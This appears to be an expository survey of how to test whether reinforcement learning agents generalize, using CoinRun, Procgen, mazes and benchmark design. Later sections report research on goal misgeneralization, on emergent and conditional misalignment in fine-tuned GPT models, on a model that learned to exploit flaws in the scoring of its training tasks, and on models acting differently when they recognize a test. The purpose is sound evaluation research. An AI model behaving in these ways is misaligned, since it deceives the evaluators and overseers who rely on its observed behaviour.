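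A changed game may simply be harder, so the researchers also trained a separate agent under each change. The agent trained with filled segments earned 77% of the reward that the original agent earned in the default game, and the agent trained with random starting positions earned 90%, so both conditions were evidently playable. This check doesn't help with missing enemies, because the agent trained in that condition earned only 14%. Removing enemies can hardly make the game harder, so that training run probably failed for some other reason.

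The most effective remedy was to begin every training episode with up to 50 random actions. This nearly doubled the reward from human starts and from the unreachable states, and the resulting agent beat the original in every condition. The result also limits what the experiment shows about deep reinforcement learning in general, because the original agent had trained from one starting state in a deterministic game. An agent can score as well there by memorizing a good route as by learning to play, so evaluators could not tell from the original agent's score in the default game which it had done.

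Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran similar tests on 17 Atari games, mostly with changes that make a game easier. In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and the changed version stops all the cars. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and earlier work had found that agents judge the ball's height from that paddle. The changed version holds the paddle still while the ball travels toward the agent. Every type of agent's average score fell significantly. The smallest drop, 20%, was for a method that uses a list of objects instead of raw pixels. One pixel-based agent, IMPALA, stayed above expert human level on average even in the changed games.

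Using easier games largely answers the objection about difficulty, and the researchers report that the 128 people they tested adapted far better than the agents. They also conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts, which is less certain. The Pong case supports this well, but stopping cars or recolouring objects also produces images that the network's visual layers have never processed. An agent could fail for that reason alone, like the maze agent that walks past a green goal.

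### What to hold out

An Atari game of this kind offers only one environment to train and test on. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) model evaluation across many environments with a contextual Markov decision process in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward. The contextual version adds a context c, which is drawn at random when an episode begins and stays fixed until it ends. The context may be a seed, an ID number or a list of parameters such as friction and gravity. It can determine the environment's layout, dynamics, reward and appearance, but the set of available actions is the same in every context.

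In the maze example, the context is the maze and the distribution over contexts is D. If R(π, C) is the average total reward of policy π over a set of contexts C, the generalization gap is

gap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test).

The gap measures different things depending on what the evaluator holds out. New episodes of a game that always starts the same way add no new contexts, so they test only whether the agent can repeat what it learned in training. New random seeds may or may not add contexts, because researchers use the word "seed" for several things. A seed can set a network's initial weights, the chance events within an episode or the layout of a level, and only a new layout seed produces a new level. Kirk and colleagues do not count the seed for chance events as a context, because nobody controls such events outside a simulator.

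An evaluator can also hold out larger units, such as whole buildings. *Learning to Navigate Using Mid-Level Visual Priors* (2019) used scans of up to 72 real buildings for training and 14 others for testing. Several agents, including those trained from scratch on raw camera images, did little better in the new buildings than a blind agent whose camera always returned the same picture. Testing on new routes through the training buildings would not have exposed this, since the agents could have memorized their appearance. However, 14 buildings are a small sample, so the Hoeffding margin for a success rate in buildings of this kind is 36 points.

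### How many levels close the gap

Most researchers who study generalization in game-playing agents train them on some levels and test them on others. Cobbe and colleagues measured how the gap between training and test performance shrank in CoinRun and in their random mazes as they added training levels. The table gives the percentage of training levels and of new levels that the agents solved. The deeper network uses the IMPALA design, and the maze agent also had a memory.

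| Training levels | CoinRun, small network: training / new | CoinRun, deeper network: training / new | Mazes, deeper network: training / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.7 / 72.5 | 97.7 / 84.8 | 92.1 / 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 97.7 / 95.9 | 92.9 / 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 98.0 / 97.8 | 99.2 / 87.5 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 / 90.0 | 98.1 / 98.3 | 98.8 / 99.4 |

The maze agent needed 128,000 mazes before the gap between its scores on training mazes and new ones vanished. With 1,000 mazes, its training score of 92% would have greatly overstated its 68% on new ones. The number of levels needed also depends on the network. At 4,000 CoinRun levels, the deeper network had almost closed the gap, while the small one still had a 12-point gap.

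*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to Procgen, 16 games with computer-generated levels. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding levels also raised training scores, whereas in supervised learning more data usually makes the training set harder to fit. The researchers suggest that easy levels in a large set teach skills that help with difficult ones.

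They also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, in which completing one level led to the next. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. But when they played levels in random order, their performance showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. As in Amidar, the score could rise steadily during training even if the agent was just memorizing a route.

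Training on thousands of levels takes a lot of compute, so the Procgen paper recommended 500 training levels, or 200 in an easier version. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still follows this convention, training on the first 200 levels and testing on later ones.

Kirk and colleagues noted that an agent acting at random is likely to have no gap between its scores on training levels and new levels, since it does equally badly on both. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, therefore measured the score of random play on the same levels as the trained agents in eight of the games. In Heist, agents trained for 8 million steps scored 2.88 on new levels and random play scored 3.15, a difference within the noise. Longer training raised the score on the training levels to about twice that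 of random play but did not improve the score on new levels.

Keshari also found that scores can depend on how the evaluator chooses actions from the network's output, which gives a probability for each action. The evaluator can sample an action from those probabilities or always take the most probable one. In the game Miner, the same trained networks scored 5.93 on new levels with sampling and 0.60 when always taking the most probable action, while random play scored 1.17. An agent that always takes the most probable action may keep repeating a failed move, whereas sampling would eventually lead it to try another, though Keshari did not isolate the cause. Neither method is better in general, since always taking the most probable action gave higher scores in Fruitbot.

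In nine of the eleven earlier Procgen codebases that evaluate on new levels, the evaluation code inherited one of the two methods without an explicit choice between them. Keshari does not claim that any published number is wrong. The study is a preprint by one researcher, and its main runs were only about a third as long as the Procgen paper recommends for the easier version. Networks that have trained longer may favour one action more strongly, which would shrink the difference. Still, a guarantee about a frozen policy is of little use if the test report doesn't make clear which policy the evaluator froze.

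### Why more levels do not change the regime

Kirk and colleagues point out that even a gap of zero on thousands of new levels can't show how an agent would respond to a chosen change, such as a change in gravity or the number of enemies. In a benchmark such as Procgen, the researcher chooses only the seeds and the generator determines everything else, so the researcher can vary only how many levels the agent trains on. Success on the test levels is therefore in-distribution generalization.

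A state that an agent could not have reached in training can still lie inside the training regime. No sequence of moves turns one maze into another, so every state in a new maze is unreachable for an agent trained on other mazes. *Explore-Go* (2024) points out that these states still count as in-distribution if the new maze comes from the same distribution as the old ones. A new CoinRun level is likewise unreachable but inside the regime. The filled segment in Amidar was both unreachable and outside the regime, because every training game had begun with an empty board. The definition of extrapolation by Witty and colleagues covers both cases, so high extrapolation performance on new levels from the same generator would not predict how an agent copes with a new kind of change.

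In CoinRun, the coin lies at the far right of every level, so even testing on unlimited levels cannot distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that runs to the right. A later experiment moved the coin to tell them apart.

Kirk and colleagues argue that testing on levels generated from held-out seeds should be the minimum standard in reinforcement learning, since it is closer to real use than testing on the training environment. For new benchmarks, they recommend using a generator for variety while letting the researcher set the important factors directly.

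### Changing one factor at a time

Déletang and colleagues compared two agents that had to collect a reward in a square room. Agent A had trained with the reward anywhere in the room, and agent B only with the reward in the southern quadrant. On test cases with the reward in the south, A collected it in 98.8% of runs and B in 96.5%. An evaluator who saw only those cases might conclude that both agents had learned to find the reward wherever it was.

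The researchers then ran each agent 1,000 times, moving the reward before the agent acted. Agent A succeeded in about 99% of runs in every quadrant. Agent B's success rate was 99% in the south, 71% in the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north. If about 250 of each agent's runs fell in each quadrant, Hoeffding's margin is about 9 points, far less than the differences between most of the quadrants. The gradual decline suggests that B had learned something about approaching a reward, and that this carried over better to nearby positions than to distant ones.

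Agent B would average about 61% over all four quadrants. That would reveal a problem, but an agent that failed at random in 39% of runs would get the same score, and a user would need to treat the two agents very differently. If the generator rarely placed the reward in the north, the problem would barely lower the average, as with the rare free-standing blocks in the maze example. The evaluator can make every test case informative by moving the reward.

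An evaluator could instead sort ordinary test cases by the reward's position and compare the groups, if the position varies and someone has recorded it. This comparison fails when two factors always change together. In another experiment, Déletang and colleagues put a reward at one end of a T-shaped maze, and the type of floor, grass or sand, always matched the side. Two agents both found the reward in about 99% of runs. When the researchers moved the reward and left the floor alone, one agent still found it in 99.6% of runs, while the other did no better than chance because it relied on the floor. When they changed only the floor, that agent's choice of side followed it in about 99% of runs.

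A controlled change also allows a direct comparison. The evaluator can run the same agent in the same room with the same random seed, once with the reward in its original place and once with it moved, so any difference in the outcome must come from the move. Random levels usually differ in many ways at once, so if an agent fails more often in large mazes, the cause could be their size, the longer distance to the goal or the greater number of dead ends.

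The method depends on somebody thinking of the right factor to change. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that finding out what an agent follows instead of the reward can be much harder than showing that it ignores the reward. Changing one factor at a time can also miss failures that occur only when several factors change together. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, an agent trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1, so it never sees both at 0.5. It could pass every test that changes only one of the two and still fail when both are low. Testing every pair of factors would catch this, but ten factors already make 45 pairs.

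## When an agent's skill generalizes and its goal does not

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested whether CoinRun agents seek the coin or just run to the right. They trained agents with the coin in its usual place and then moved it. The agents still got past the obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

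Langosco and colleagues define this failure, called goal misgeneralization, using two reward functions. The intended objective R is the reward used in training, and the behavioural objective R′ is the reward the agent appears to maximize. An agent's goal misgeneralizes if, under new conditions, it still acts capably but earns little of R because it appears to pursue a different R′. In CoinRun, R rewards touching the coin and R′ rewards reaching the right-hand end, and on every training level an agent earns both or neither.

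*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the agent must be able to achieve the intended goal under the new conditions. It counts a model as capable of a task if the model needs only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. An agent that would have to learn from scratch how to reach a coin in the middle of a level fails this condition, however well it runs through the level. Neither definition requires the agent to represent a goal internally.

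### Loss of skill, wrong goal and wrong reward

Shah and colleagues studied an agent that moved through a simulated 3D landscape and had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. It earned a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner bot sometimes visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it lost its skill and got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it kept its skill but pursued the wrong goal, following the partner around the obstacles and collecting one penalty after another. It did far worse than an agent acting at random, even though it could observe its own rewards.

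When a reward is wrongly specified, the designers have asked for the wrong thing. If CoinRun had rewarded agents for reaching the right-hand wall, an agent that ran past the coin would have been doing what its reward encouraged. Langosco and colleagues note that such an agent scores well on its training reward, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly on it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a wrongly specified reward and a misgeneralized goal can occur together.

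To tell these two faults apart, an evaluator may need to know what feedback the agent received. InstructGPT, a language model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspect that it had trained mostly on innocent questions, for which an informative answer was always good. But its developers had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so the raters may have preferred such advice, in which case the feedback was at fault. Shah and colleagues leave open which explanation is correct.

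It matters whether an agent has lost its skill or is pursuing the wrong goal, because fixing the first problem can make the second worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of its environment and a model of its reward. A better environment model would probably reduce loss of skill, but if the reward model is biased, the agent will also plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

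To make "acts capably" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. One treats it as an agent pursuing some reward function R, and the other as a device d that follows a fixed policy without pursuing anything:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over reward functions, and

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over devices,

where η is the probability assigned to each R or d beforehand. An agent's goal has misgeneralized if its test reward is low and p_agent(τ) is on average larger than p_device(τ). The researchers tried this in a small grid with one possible goal per square. When a policy walked to where the goal used to be, the agent explanation made its path millions of times more probable than the device explanation did. For a policy that got stuck, the calculation gave only a 7% probability that it was an agent. The method needs a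 list of possible goals and quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in CoinRun the researchers counted outcomes instead.

### Moving the coin

The coin was worth 10 points and was the only source of points in the game. For the test, Langosco and colleagues placed it at a random accessible spot in each level. They counted a loss of skill when the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level, and goal misgeneralization when it reached the end without the coin. They measured losses of skill on training levels and goal misgeneralization on levels with a moved coin, so the two rates come from different episodes.

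An agent running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the researchers also calculated how often an agent would have touched an invisible coin. Agents that had always trained with the coin at the end missed it less often than this baseline implied, so the coin may have had some influence on them. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and shows that the raw score can be misleading. Its agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have scored higher because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. It did not seek out the coin and kept moving to the right, past it.

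Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some training levels. Moving it in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and moving it more often helped further. The 2% change makes little difference to the reward an agent gets for ignoring the coin. If such an agent still hit 55% of moved coins, it would lose the reward in less than 1% of training levels.

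The 2% figure doesn't carry over to other games. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the rival goal is not optimal for the true goal. Suppose a share α of training levels is distinguishing and total rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the rival goal perfectly then has an average reward at most α below the best possible. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best average, it may return this agent when α is no larger than ε.

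One set of experiments used three games, including one where a mouse moved through mazes and the cheese usually lay in the top left corner. With standard training, agents pursued the wrong goal until levels that distinguished it from the intended goal made up about 10% of the total in two of the games and about 1% in the third. Other methods concentrated training on levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible reward. In the corner game, all of these methods worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. But in a game with keys and chests, one of them did worse than standard training because it estimated the shortfall badly. All of this assumes that designers can generate distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them.

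### What one reward score mixes together

A reward score depends on both an agent's skill and its goal. In a hypothetical example, agent A always heads for the coin but is clumsy and dies before reaching it in 40% of levels, wherever the coin is. Agent B never dies and always runs right, and 60% of random coin positions lie on its route. Each cell gives the percentage of levels in which the agent collects the coin / reaches the end without it / dies.

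| Test levels | Agent A (clumsy, seeks coin) | Agent B (skilled, runs right) |
|---|---|---|
| Coin at the far right | 60 / 0 / 40 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Coin placed at random | 60 / 0 / 40 | 60 / 40 / 0 |
| Coin always off B's route | 60 / 0 / 40 | 0 / 100 / 0 |

On ordinary held-out levels, B looks like a much better agent. With coins placed at random, the two agents get the same reward, and only the other two outcomes show that they fail for different reasons. The reward score reveals B's goal only when the coin lies off B's route, because "get the coin" and "run right" require different actions only in that case. A test of an agent's goal therefore has to include such cases, and when the agent doesn't do what was intended, the evaluator should record what it did instead.

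Agent B might instead be heading for the wall at the end of the level, and none of the levels in the table would distinguish that from running right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. Their agent continued through the wall in all 114 runs in which it got that far, as expected if it had learned to run right rather than to go to the wall.

### Language models

Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, using only a prompt. The prompt contained ten short dialogues in which the model asks the user for the unknown values in an expression such as x + y − 3 and then evaluates it. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked what 6 was and gave the answer, 8, only after the user had told it. The prompt included an instruction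 to give the value once all the variables were known. However, all ten examples were consistent with both the intended rule and the rule "ask at least one question, then answer".

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, can make it misbehave much more widely, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and one proposed remedy is to mix in harmless data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on such mixtures and collected 100 answers to each of eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. But when the prompt also asked for the answer as a Python string, which made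 it resemble the insecure training examples, models trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

In another experiment, 20% of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

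Dubiński and colleagues also took models trained only on insecure code and trained them further on 10,000 harmless conversations. This worked well but not completely. GPT-4o's misalignment rate with the Python instruction fell to 0.41%, or roughly 10 answers out of 2,400, which was still about ten times the rate without the instruction. The researchers describe their set-up as small-scale and artificial. Their experiments are also not strictly cases of goal misgeneralization, because the training data contained the bad behaviour. But the standard questions failed as CoinRun's ordinary levels did, because a well-behaved model and a conditionally misaligned one answer them alike.

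In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a related result for a model that had become misaligned after learning to exploit flaws in the scoring of its training tasks. According to *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), standard training on human feedback made the model behave well in chat evaluations but not in agentic tasks, where a model acts over several steps. The researchers constructed the setting, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often it does. *Questionnaire Responses* concludes more generally that developers who rely on such training assume that good behaviour in selected training examples will carry over once the model runs inside a scaffold, the software that lets it act as an agent, and that this assumption needs separate evidence.

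Such evidence has to come from what the model does. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test of this kind, using simulated financial transactions with fixed rules. It compares a model that can only write text with one that can also carry out transactions, and separately records what the model says, which violations it attempts and which succeed. Even if a test covers the right cases, a model that can recognize it as a test may act differently in use.

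### Whether the agent has a goal at all

A claim about an agent's "real" goal may go beyond what any test could establish. In the CoinRun experiment, the trained system included a policy, which chose actions, and a critic, which predicted future reward and so guided the policy's training. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave its highest values when the agent was at the end wall, and that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The policy moved the agent straight through the wall when that was possible. The two components thus fit different goals, neither of which was to get the coin.

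Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no objective measurement could settle which goal an agent has. A mouse that runs towards cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, something yellow or relief from hunger, and several of these descriptions may predict its behaviour equally well. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a model of the agent fits it, rather than a property of the agent itself.

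The usual reply is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains it, this means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires because doing so predicts what it will do, without claiming anything about what the system really is. Shah and colleagues base their definition on this idea. A user of the CoinRun agent doesn't need to know whether it "wants" to go right, only whether it will leave the coin behind. The choice between two descriptions of an agent matters in practice only if they predict different actions in some situation the agent will meet, and in that case a test can separate them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly argues that there may be no ground truth about exactly which belief a system holds, but that some attributions can still be told apart. Rajcic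 and Søgaard themselves accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in appropriate settings.

This reply is convincing as long as the predictions have themselves passed tests. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* provides some evidence that they can. The study trained 108 agents to reach one or two goal objects in turn, then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. There were 276 pairs of objects and 100 episodes per pair. For each agent, the researchers fitted a score to every object so that

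P(agent prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score(B) − score(A))).

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the object pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often for 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training did not require this consistency, because the training mazes never contained two objects to choose between. But the remaining pairs were a random sample of the same 276, so the figure applies to choices among these objects in mazes of this kind.

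In the same study, a model fitted to agents trained on one goal successfully predicted, from training history alone, the preferences of agents trained on two goals in sequence. This is a harder test than a random split. Applying such predictions to a different set-up would still be risky. Shape generally influenced the agents in this study more than colour did, but in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

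## Building and reading out-of-regime tests

Moving the coin in CoinRun was an out-of-regime test because the coin's new position was outside the training regime but the intended rule still determined what the agent should do. A test can also go outside the regime by changing a size, combining familiar parts in a new way, or changing a feature such as colour.

Several other tests can look similar. The maze agent, which trained on loop-free mazes with sides from 3 to 25, helps to tell them apart:

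- An out-of-regime test might use loop-free mazes with sides of 35 and a longer time limit.
- A harder test might use mazes with sides of 25 and the goal unusually far from the start. Such mazes are rare in training, but they do occur, so they lie inside the regime.
- An adversarial test uses whatever mazes a search program finds that make this particular agent fail. The failures show that weak spots exist, but not how common they are or which factor causes them.
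- A transfer task changes the rule itself, for example by requiring the agent to visit every dead end before it touches the goal. An agent that fails may still have learned the original rule perfectly.

Each altered-rule problem in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* stated its new definition, so the rule "apply the definitions given" still determined the answer, even though the problems look like transfer tasks.

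### Novelty mixed with difficulty

Mazes with sides of 35 are outside the regime and also harder, so a lower score on them has two possible causes. These causes are particularly hard to separate in *CELLARC* (Lžičař, 2025), a benchmark built from cellular automata. A one-dimensional cellular automaton is a row of coloured cells that all change at once. A fixed rule determines each cell's next colour from a small window of cells around it. Each puzzle shows five rows and what the hidden rule turned them into after one to three steps. The solver must predict the result for a sixth row and is scored on the percentage of cells it gets right.

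Three quantities affect how hard a puzzle is. Coverage is the share of windows in the sixth row that also occur in the five example rows. Langton's λ is the share of possible windows that the rule does not turn into the background colour, and entropy measures how unpredictable the cells' colours are. Lžičař put the 1,000 puzzles with the lowest coverage and the highest λ and entropy into an extrapolation set, then drew another 1,000 at random from the rest for an ordinary test. The results, in percent of cells, were:

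| Solver | Random test set | Extrapolation set |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on 95,000 puzzles | 58.0 | 32.4 |
| Lookup table built from the five examples | 52.5 | 29.8 |
| Always the most frequent colour in the puzzle | 50.4 | 28.2 |

The transformer lost 25.6 points. The other two solvers lost 22.7 and 22.2 points, even though they never trained on other puzzles and so had no training regime for the test to fall outside. Most of the transformer's drop is therefore probably due to the puzzles being harder.

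The extrapolation set is also less new than its name suggests. All its rules are chaotic, but so are 59% of the rules in the whole dataset. In 87% of its puzzles and 24% of the training puzzles, the rule is totalistic, meaning that a cell's next colour depends only on the sum of the numbers that represent the colours in its window. The set is at the far end of the training distribution, so Lžičař describes it as out of distribution in difficulty.

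Low coverage also means that the examples may not contain enough information to determine the answer. With three colours and windows of three cells, there are 27 possible windows. Without prior knowledge of the type of rule, a solver can only guess the output for a window it hasn't seen. With the knowledge that the rule is totalistic, it needs only one example for each of the seven possible sums. Whether a puzzle is solvable therefore depends on the solver's prior knowledge of such rules.

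The same generator could produce a cleaner test because it sets rule type, coverage and λ separately. An evaluator could withhold one rule type from training and choose test puzzles that match the training puzzles in coverage, λ and entropy.

### How to construct the test

1. Name the factor, and state which values occurred in training and which occur in the test. "Sides of 27 to 45, where training stopped at 25" is specific enough, but "more challenging mazes" isn't.
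2. Show that the intended rule still fixes the right answer, and that the agent has the information and time to apply it. In larger mazes, the limit of 500 steps has to rise.
3. Hold difficulty constant, or measure it by training a second agent on the new regime.
4. Confirm that the factor was absent from training by searching the training data, including any data from earlier stages of training.
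5. Write down beforehand what score the intended rule would get, and what score each suspected shortcut would get.
6. Train the agent from enough random seeds to tell a real difference from luck.

Training a second agent makes it possible to split a drop in score into two parts. Let A be the first agent's score on new cases from the old regime and B its score on the new regime. Let C be the second agent's score on held-out cases from the new regime. Then

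A − B = (A − C) + (C − B).

Suppose an agent scores 95% in its training regime and 40% in the test regime, while a second agent trained in the test regime scores 70% there. The first agent's score drops by 55 points. About 25 of those points reflect the difficulty of the test regime, and the other 30 reflect skill that did not carry over. This split depends on how well the second agent was trained. For example, using the score from Witty and colleagues' failed training run on Amidar without enemies as the second agent's score would have greatly overstated the difficulty.

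Writing down predictions before running a test can show that the test is useless. For example, we can't distinguish the wall-follower from a systematic explorer by testing them in larger loop-free mazes, but we can by using mazes with free-standing blocks.

The number of seeds needed depends on how much a method's score varies between training runs. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two methods' averages over n seeds each has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For σ = 3 points, that is 4.2 points with one seed per method and 0.9 points with 20.

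### New combinations and larger sizes

SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018, is an early and well-known test of whether networks can handle new combinations of familiar words. It contains about 20,000 commands, such as "walk twice", which a network has to translate into a sequence of actions. On a random split, the networks got more than 99% of the commands right. In another split, "jump" occurred in training only on its own, while verbs such as "walk" occurred in many combinations. The best network got only about 1% of the combinations with "jump" right.

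Difficulty can't explain this result, because "jump twice" is no more complicated than "walk twice". Accuracy does depend on what the network has seen of the withheld item. When "turn left" was the command that occurred only on its own, accuracy was about 90%, probably because turning left is also part of the translations of other commands, such as "walk left". Shintani's splits by carrying apply the same idea to addition.

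Size is easy to increase with a generator but hard to change without changing other things too. *DecArena* (Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as agents in a network, where each agent can use only its own tools, can message only its neighbours, and has no map of the network. A task arrives at one agent and may require tools held by agents several steps away.

The researchers trained models on networks of 10 and 50 agents and reserved networks of 100, 500 and 1,000 for testing. They also withheld one type of network, in which agents with similar tools tend to be neighbours. Every network is connected and every tool has an owner, so each task is solvable wherever it arrives.

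Larger networks also differ in path length and in tools per agent. In randomly connected networks, the average shortest path between two agents grows from 2.4 steps with 50 agents to 4.1 with 1,000. The number of tools stays at 372, so at least half the agents in the largest networks own none, while every agent in a network of 10 owns at least 17. Cheng and colleagues sort cases by the distance to the farthest tool needed, which makes it possible to control for path length. If an agent succeeds among 50 agents when the farthest tool is two steps away, but fails at the same distance among 1,000, longer paths can't be the reason.

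The results provide little evidence about the effect of network size. The models the researchers trained completed only 0.2% to 5.7% of tasks overall, which leaves little room for a decline in larger networks, and the published tables don't break these figures down by size. The tasks are feasible in practice, since one 30-billion-parameter model completed 72.8% of them when the software forwarded every request to all neighbours. When the researchers identified each tool's owner and a route to it for the first agent only, three models' completion rates rose from between 2.5% and 6.4% to about 33%. Not knowing where the tools are therefore explains some of the failures, but the models still failed about two-thirds of the tasks when given this information.

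### Withheld features

An evaluator can withhold some values inside a range instead of extending it. In *LeAct*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) taught an 8-billion-parameter language model to play poker from the moves of a solver, a program that computes near-optimal play. The model wrote several explanations for each of the solver's moves, then trained on those that made it more likely to choose that move.

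In a version of Leduc Hold'em with ten ranks, the model trained on the ranks 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and played with 3, 5, 7, 9 and jack. Its error, measured against the solver, was 0.716 on these unseen ranks, compared with 0.0019 on a random hold-out in another game, Flop Hold'em. This difference can't be attributed to the unseen ranks, because the games differ too. In many Flop Hold'em situations the best move is almost certain, which keeps the average error low.

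A comparison within Leduc is fairer. The model's error was 0.037 when it trained on the full game, about a nineteenth of its error on unseen ranks. Even this comparison probably overstates how much unseen ranks raise the error, because the full-game model was tested on situations it had trained on. Yang and colleagues conclude that their method makes the failure less severe but doesn't achieve clean transfer. A model that trained on the same five ranks by copying moves without explanations had an error of 2.110, so the training method strongly affected how well the model extrapolated.

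The test is also easier than it looks, because four of the five test ranks lie between two training ranks. A player who knows the order of the cards can estimate how to play a 7 from how to play a 6 and an 8, and a language model has almost certainly learned that order during pretraining.

In the same study, a robotics test is labeled "out-of-distribution" because no model in a pool of leading language models had fully solved any of its 20 cube-stacking tasks. Selecting tasks this way guarantees that they are hard for those models, but it doesn't identify any factor missing from training other than a successful example to copy.

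### Changed hidden rules

In the benchmark *TAPE* (Pan, 2026), the agent faces a row of 32 cells, each 0 or 1, and tries to turn them all to 0 within 32 steps. At each step it flips one cell, and then one of 256 possible cellular automaton rules updates the whole row. The rule is hidden and stays the same throughout an episode. The agent trains on some rules, and Pan tests it on 30 others.

The environment's rule changes, but the designers' intended solution is still to work out how the row behaves and steer it to zero, so this is not a transfer task.

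Pan trained seven kinds of agent with 20 seeds each. The agents succeeded in 6.2% to 8.2% of episodes with training rules and 3.6% to 5.6% with held-out rules. The drop is consistent, with narrow confidence intervals, but hard to interpret.

The agents may have barely learned the task. Under rule 0, every cell becomes 0 at the first update, so any action succeeds. If one rule in twenty behaved like this, a random agent would score about 5%. As in Keshari's study of Procgen, interpreting the gap requires first comparing the scores with random play.

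The task may also be too hard. A planner that knows the true rule and tries 512 action sequences before each step succeeds in only 18.7% of episodes. Pan notes that this is not an upper limit, because the planner looks only eight steps ahead. Pan found that every rule was solvable on a row of 16 cells, so the smaller version is better suited to finding failures of generalization.

Finally, the held-out rules may be harder than the training rules. The method that selected them favoured variety, and 22 of the 30 are chaotic. Pan also tested a program that keeps a list of possible rules and updates their probabilities after each step. It succeeded in 27.3% of episodes with training rules and 20.2% with held-out ones, so it lost about a quarter of its successes, while the learned agents lost 30% to 42% of theirs. If the program's list already included the held-out rules, its loss would suggest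 that difficulty also explains much of the agents' loss.

When success is rare, a finer measure can help, and Pan recommends also reporting the share of cells that are wrong at the end of an episode. But in the table that compares episodes of different lengths, this share equals one minus the success rate for every agent. That would mean every failed episode ended with all the cells wrong, which is implausible, so the figure adds no information about how close the agents came.

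### Moved objects and changed instructions

A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. Researchers often test such models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as picking up and placing objects. *APT* (2026) points out that LIBERO is an in-distribution test, because training and evaluation use the same tasks, objects and style of instruction.

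*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) varied the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Models that scored above 90% on the standard test fell to 0.0% when these changes were combined, and the paper concludes that they had memorized sequences of movements and layouts. The position test is strong evidence for this because it swaps the starting places of familiar objects and keeps the instruction the same, so only the arrangement is new. A model that replays a memorized movement should reach for the place where the object used to be.

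*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varied seven factors and found that modest changes to some, such as the camera angle or the robot's starting pose, cut success from 95% to below 30%. Changes to the wording of instructions made little difference, but further experiments showed that the models tended to ignore the instructions completely, so this robustness is not evidence that they understood language well.

The task test in *LIBERO-PRO* checks whether a model follows its instruction by naming a different object in the same scene. A model that follows the instruction should reach for the new object, while one that ignores it should still reach for the old one. Rewording the instruction can't reveal this difference, because both models should still do the original task.

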